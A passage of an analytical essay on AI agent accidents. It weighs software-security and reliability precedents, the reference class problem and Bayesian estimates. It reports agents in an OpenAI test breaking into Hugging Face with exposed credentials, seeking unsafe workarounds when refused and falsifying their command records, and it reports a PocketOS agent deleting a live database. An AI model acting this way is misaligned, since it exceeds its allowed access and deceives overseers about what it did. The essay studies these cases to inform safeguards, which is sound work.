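The measure is not quite suited to that conclusion. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the share of attempts that pass. An agent that destroyed a database in one run out of 100 would score 99%, even if it had worked methodically towards the deletion throughout that run. The measure shows whether a failure recurs from run to run, not whether the agent was pursuing a goal during the run that failed, and one such run may be enough to cause harm.

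Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded the right things. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, where they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. The Hugging Face case fits this exception. OpenAI says that its training had rewarded cheating, and the agents did fail consistently. Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in. However, they were reading each other's messages, so they were not independent.

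The remedy for an accident depends on whether it is random or consistent. Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias, and the study found that it worked on science questions. A deletion can't be averaged after it has happened, but an owner could require three separate runs of an agent to agree before anything is deleted. If each run wrongly chose deletion one time in 100, and independently, all three would do so one time in a million. This would not have saved the iCloud files in Wang and colleagues' simulation, because both commercial agents lost them in every session and all three runs would have made the same mistake.

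### Signs of a broken rule inside the model

Unlike the calendar program, which contains no rule against crashing, an agent's model may contain something like a rule. Anthropic has looked inside its models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear when a model deals with a particular concept. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview analyses features that the company associates with "transgressive action", and Anthropic found that such features were often active while a model was taking a reckless step.

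The finding is uncertain because researchers name a feature after the texts in which it is active, and the name may imply too much. If a user has written "never touch the live database", a feature for forbidden actions could be active merely because the conversation mentions a prohibition. An active feature also doesn't show that the model weighed the prohibition and decided to ignore it. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because they don't have access to the model's internals.

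The records from OpenAI provide a partial check with another company's models. They contain the reasoning that agents wrote in plain words before acting. METR's reviewers read a sample of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often wrote that what they or others were doing did not match the intent of the task. This reasoning is better evidence than an apology written afterwards, like the one at PocketOS, though it may still leave out some of what led to the action.

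If these signs are reliable, they weaken the comparison with ordinary bugs, but they also give owners a warning, which bugs don't. OpenAI ran its products' automatic reviewer on records of the incident and reports that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Detection was easy because the agents, unlike human attackers, left their plans in the log. They went to great lengths to falsify the record of their commands, but METR saw no interest in altering their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read it. Anthropic warns in its card that its present methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic misaligned action in much more advanced systems, so the warnings may not remain this plain.

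### One weakness, two kinds of harm

The weaknesses in the Hugging Face case were ordinary, whatever we call the case itself. The agents used credentials that people had left in public view, which any criminal could have used too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) argues that security and safety harms often call for the same protection. It gives the example of a company rule that refunds above $50 require approval. An attacker can break the rule through a trick, and an agent can break it through an honest mistake. Whether the rule counts as safety or security depends on which source of risk one has in mind, not on how the rule is written.

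An attack could have caused the same deletion at PocketOS. If the agent had read a web page on which a stranger had planted an instruction to delete the company's storage, it could have found the same all-powerful token in the same file and sent the same command. The rental firms would have lost their bookings just as fast. A token that could only change web domains would have stopped both the mistake and the attack. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving each person or program only the access its job requires.

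Hong and colleagues studied how many such rules ordinary code could enforce, without relying on the model's judgement, in three sets of tests for agents with narrow jobs, such as airline customer service. Code could enforce 74% of the safety and security rules, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, for example that a flight has not departed before the agent cancels it. When the rules were only in their instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. With the checks in place, they completed at least as many tasks as before. One explanation that Hong and colleagues offer is that the agent learns from a refusal what went wrong and can look for a safe alternative.

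At OpenAI, agents that were refused an action looked for unsafe alternatives. An airline agent has few tools, so its search soon ends at something permitted. An agent that can run any command has many more alternatives to try. Hong and colleagues find that the tests with checkable rules all concern agents with narrow jobs, and a complete list of rules for a coding agent would be hard to write.

A safeguard against both accidents and attacks doesn't always work equally well against both. Railway's 48-hour undo window does less against an attacker who knows about it than against a mistake, since the attacker could copy the data before deleting it, or keep the owner from noticing for three days. Similarly, the $50 rule stops an agent that misreads a price and tries to refund $60, but an attacker who controls the agent could have it pay $49 a hundred times. An agent that nobody controls might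 also split an $80 refund into two payments of $40, because the customer is owed the money and two small payments finish the task. To prevent either, the company would need to limit the total refunded to each customer.

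## Which past record to reason from

A company can cap refunds or narrow an agent's access before anything goes wrong. To forecast whether most companies will do so in time, one side of the dispute reasons from past cases in software security and the other from past cases in ordinary software reliability.

### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty with this kind of reasoning in the nineteenth century. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so the two statistics lead to opposite conclusions about whether he should go. Any case belongs to many classes, which can give different estimates, and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

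Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem also affects the main rivals to the definition of probability as a frequency within a group, including some that treat probability as a personal degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it affected only the frequency definition. Hájek argues that the definitions that escape it leave unclear why anyone should act on a probability at all. He suggests that every probability is a probability given some description, so Smith has one probability as an Englishman and another as a consumptive, without contradiction. But he concedes that a practical problem remains, because Smith still has to decide whether to go to Madeira.

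The owner of a coding agent has the same problem when estimating how soon accidental deletions will become rarer. Software makers have repaired all sorts of defects in the past, at very different speeds:

- A company that began to use Microsoft's crash reports halved its share of Windows kernel crashes in five months.
- Reports of old vulnerabilities in OpenBSD took about seven and a half years to halve.
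- Antivirus drivers did not show the steady yearly improvement that most other drivers did.

An agent that deletes databases resembles all of these because it is software that somebody is trying to repair. These figures measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to speed.

One response is to use a narrower class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For the owner, that might be accidents in which a language model with access to tools deletes live data. But public collections contain only dozens of harmful accidents of any kind from the past two years, and the makers replaced their models several times in that time. A class limited to accidents that closely resemble the next one is therefore too small to give a reliable estimate.

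The problem is less severe for someone who makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce it efficiently, although they can't solve it for an individual case. For example, an insurer that covers 10,000 agents could compare its estimates with the claims for each industry, model and type of task, and correct the estimates that were wrong. It couldn't do this for the first explosion that an agent causes at a chemical plant, because there would be no earlier claims of that kind.

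### Choosing by causes

A better rule is to choose past cases that share the features that cause the outcome. If the climate of Madeira affects the lungs, the condition of John Smith's lungs matters more than his nationality. *The propensity theory* (2007) takes this approach to the reference class problem, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) treats the problem as finding which objective facts should constrain a person's degree of belief about a single case.

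A weakness of the rule is that people have to know the causes first, and the two sides disagree about the causes of software insecurity. But they can at least compare the records one feature at a time. The five features in this table affect whether failures lead to lasting improvement.

| Feature | Software security | Ordinary reliability | Agent mishaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers the failure | An attacker who looks for defects | Users, by chance | Mostly an agent that makes a mistake, sometimes one that searches for a way past an obstacle |
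| Whether anyone notices | Often late, because intruders hide | At once for a crash, perhaps after years for a wrong result | Soon for missing data, late or never for other harm |
| Who pays | Often customers and other outsiders | Often the user, who can complain or change supplier | The owner, the owner's customers and sometimes strangers |
| Whether a repair lasts | Often not, because attackers look for another way in | Usually, though a repair can add a new bug | Limits on access last, but changes to a model may not |
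| How widely one fault spreads | To every machine that lacks the patch | To every copy that meets the triggering condition | To every product that uses the same model, with different results in each |

Agent accidents most closely resemble ordinary reliability failures in the first row. The break-in at Hugging Face is an exception, because the agents there spent days looking for weaknesses. The other rows are more mixed.

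In the second row, the owner will notice a missing database, but the public may never hear about it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty has important limits. Its two examples of the risk of under-reporting are a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a public library of software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light only later. If other companies don't learn of an accident, they can't repair the same fault in their own systems.

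PocketOS bore some of the cost of its agent's mistake, but so did the rental firms and their customers, who had not chosen the agent. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test either. Governments may shift more of the cost to the makers of the agents. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual attorneys general. They object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it shifts attention from managers' decisions to the model's behaviour. They warn that investigators who accept the phrase may end up building the company's defence. It is too early to know whether the inquiries will cost OpenAI more than TJX paid for its breach.

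Self-driving cars offer some evidence on the last two rows. They are not language-model agents, but they are AI systems that act in the world and mostly fail without an attacker. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company, recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Officials in Austin reported further incidents after an earlier software update. The bus drivers weren't trying to defeat that update, so a repair can fail even without an attacker. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that in June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving. A fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet, but the company can also withdraw or repair the software everywhere at once.

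### How far insecurity should change a belief

Someone might give a 50% probability to the claim that software makers generally leave costly defects unrepaired. Learning that software has stayed insecure for decades should raise that probability, by an amount that depends on what else could explain the insecurity.

If the claim is true, persistent insecurity is very likely, say 95%. If it is false, and makers generally do repair costly defects, software could still stay insecure because attackers keep finding new ones. Call the probability of that q. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

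revised belief = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × q)

| q, the chance that attackers alone would keep software insecure | Revised belief that makers generally leave costly defects unrepaired |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measured. But the table shows that insecurity alone is weak evidence about makers if attackers would probably have caused it anyway. To reach 90%, one would have to think that software would almost certainly have become secure if makers had repaired their costly defects. The example of Paddy and Brian gives a reason to doubt that, because Paddy still gets in even though Brian works hard.

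Counting more insecure companies adds less evidence than it seems to, because the companies face the same kinds of attackers. If attackers are strong enough to keep one diligent company insecure, they can probably do the same to others. If q is 80%, treating ten insecure companies as independent pieces of evidence raises the belief to 85%, which is too high.

Details about how companies behave are more informative. Some causes of insecurity don't involve attackers, and evidence of those causes is harder to explain if makers are diligent. For example, the existence of attackers doesn't explain why elspood's client left a known flaw in place year after year. But a few striking examples don't show what most makers do, and security testers remember the worst clients.

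The same person should also take into account that ordinary software became more reliable. Suppose, again for illustration, that this improvement would be 30% likely if makers generally left costly defects unrepaired, and 80% likely if they didn't. A 54% belief that makers leave them unrepaired then falls to 31%, and a 70% belief falls to 47%. The calculation assumes that the two records are independent evidence, given how makers behave. On these numbers, the good record of telephone exchanges outweighs the bad record of security.

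But the claim is too vague, because it doesn't specify who bears the cost. A telephone company loses money when its exchange fails, while consumers bear most of the damage from a breach at a retailer. A narrower claim, that makers leave defects unfixed when other people bear the losses, would predict both records. It is also more useful for agents, because it draws attention to contracts, liability and the rental firms that had no say in PocketOS's choice of software.

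### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, give the best-known defence of reasoning from earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society deeply but gradually, as people and institutions learn to use it, so by "normal" they don't mean harmless or dull.

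They expect developers and the companies that deploy AI to handle accidents, much as makers and users of other technologies have. A poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying, so in many cases the market gives companies enough reason to improve it. They think regulation should fill the gaps. They prefer controls outside the model, such as limits on access, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and reversible actions, to relying on training models to behave well.

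Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes four self-driving car companies. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to close. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits. They think that safety helped cause these differences. Four companies are too few to establish that, and it was regulators who took away Cruise's licence. The example is therefore better evidence that markets and regulators together reward safety than that markets alone do.

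They also discuss cases that went badly, in which garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines competed by neglecting safety because other people bore the costs. This ended once regulation made the companies pay those costs. Social media is a more recent case, in which harm is hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow. An agent's accident can resemble either kind. A command clearly deleted the PocketOS database, but PocketOS and Railway still disagreed about who was to blame.

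Narayanan and Kapoor make some exceptions to their optimism about accidents. An agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and its maker going out of business afterward would not make up for the loss. They consider this concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself, which is one reason they want many competing systems. They treat an agent escaping and copying itself as a case of misalignment, meaning that the agent acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and they call catastrophic misalignment speculative.

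Part of their reply to that worry is that a system must prove itself on less important work before anyone trusts it with more. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would soon be shut down and redesigned. This is a good argument about frequent misbehaviour, but it is weaker for rare failures. An agent that does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of getting through a 500-task trial without a disaster, and its owner may then give it more access.

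They also write that AI risk has "no useful reference class" from which to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. This is consistent with their use of history, because they use it to learn which incentives and controls work, not to calculate a rate. For example, one can learn from steamboats that companies neglect safety when passengers bear the losses from accidents, without using the frequency of boiler explosions to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

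### What changed after the break-ins

In a September 2025 guide to the essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Both claims are hard to reconcile with an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer used the research model involved. If OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by giving them tools and computers that turned out to have a route to the internet, then "deployment" includes a large part of development, and developers need to start controlling AI before they release a product.

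They responded in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and say that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They now add that controlling agents "is not a solved problem", and that it will stay possible as agents improve only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They want research into better controls, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and organisational changes so that companies use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They remain cautiously optimistic, and the essay describes how new evidence has changed their views on safety.

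This still supports learning from earlier technologies, but more conditionally than before. If known methods would have prevented the break-in and OpenAI did not use them, the failure was partly organisational, and security has a long record of such failures.

### Objections to both records

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs but not their view of risk. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it acquires abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this could justify extraordinary government restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't hold attackers back. But they think restrictions on the most capable models would gain a few months at most, and prefer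 to put the effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of resilience is computer security. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down large shopping sites. People responded with better browsers, automated testing, faster patches and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, but they see a partial success in the same history that others cite as a failure. Both can be right, because software can remain full of flaws while the people who use it get better at limiting the damage. For agents, getting better at limiting damage helps only if there is time to respond and recover, as there is when a deleted database can be restored within an undo window, but not when a chlorine leak kills people.

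oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), agrees that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs, but disputes the step from gradual effects to a normal technology. A change can arrive gradually, *AI is not normal technology* argues, without being continuous with the past. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint about the word. The post reads Narayanan as expecting systems that can eventually replace people in much of what they do, and argues that no one should call such systems normal. Prospect (2025) describes AI as "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

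Taken further, these objections suggest that neither security nor ordinary reliability is a good guide, because agents gain new abilities every year, unlike a payroll program. An owner who learned in 2024 what an agent could break had learned little about what its successor could break in 2026. The objection is strong for the trigger, the first row of the feature table. A more capable agent can search for a way around an obstacle that would have stopped a weaker one, so accidents may be triggered less by chance and more by something like an attacker.

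The objection is weaker for the other rows. A model's new abilities don't change who pays for a lost database, or whether a company tells others about the loss. A token that can only change web domains still restricts a more capable agent, unless the agent finds another token. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system and so don't disappear when the system improves. In a footnote to their guide, they acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

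### Two predictions

People who say that agents will become safe may mean that common mishaps, such as deleting the wrong folder, will become rarer. They may also mean that companies will prevent rare catastrophes, such as an explosion that kills hundreds of people, before the first one happens. Someone can accept the first prediction and reject the second.

The record of ordinary reliability supports the first, and even the record of security gives it some support. The two records differ mainly in speed and in how many new faults new code brings. Rule violations by agents have already fallen in tests.

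The total number of accidents can rise even as the rate per task falls. If the rate halves every year while the number of tasks triples, accidents rise by 50% a year. The prediction should therefore specify whether the rate or the total is expected to fall.

Ordinary reliability gives the second prediction much less support, because a hundredfold drop in failures doesn't imply a hundredfold drop in catastrophes. In the fleet of 11,400 copies, each catastrophic bug remained until it had caused one catastrophe.

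Software security offers no better evidence that companies learn in time from small losses. Least privilege and aircraft certification are better precedents for prevention because both apply before anything goes wrong, but they work through engineering and regulation rather than by learning from mishaps.

The industries that Narayanan and Kapoor cite are less encouraging on this point. New York State's major factory safety reforms came after a 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 garment workers. A society can fail to prevent such a disaster even if it later recovers and regulates well.

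No agent is publicly known to have caused a catastrophe, but that isn't very reassuring either. If catastrophes happened at random at a constant rate, two years without one would rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year, at 95% confidence. People are also giving agents more work and more access, so the past two years may understate the risk in the next two.

Small accidents help prevent catastrophes that have the same cause. In the PocketOS accident, car rental firms lost their bookings because a token had too many permissions. A similar token could do far more harm at a company that runs a power grid, but a grid operator that reads about PocketOS can replace its own tokens. Suppose that 80% of catastrophic faults cause a smaller accident first, and that companies repair 90% of those faults in time. They would then prevent 72% of the catastrophes. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused no smaller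 accident first. Nobody knows either percentage for agents, but investigators could begin to estimate the first by checking whether a smaller accident with the same cause preceded each serious one.
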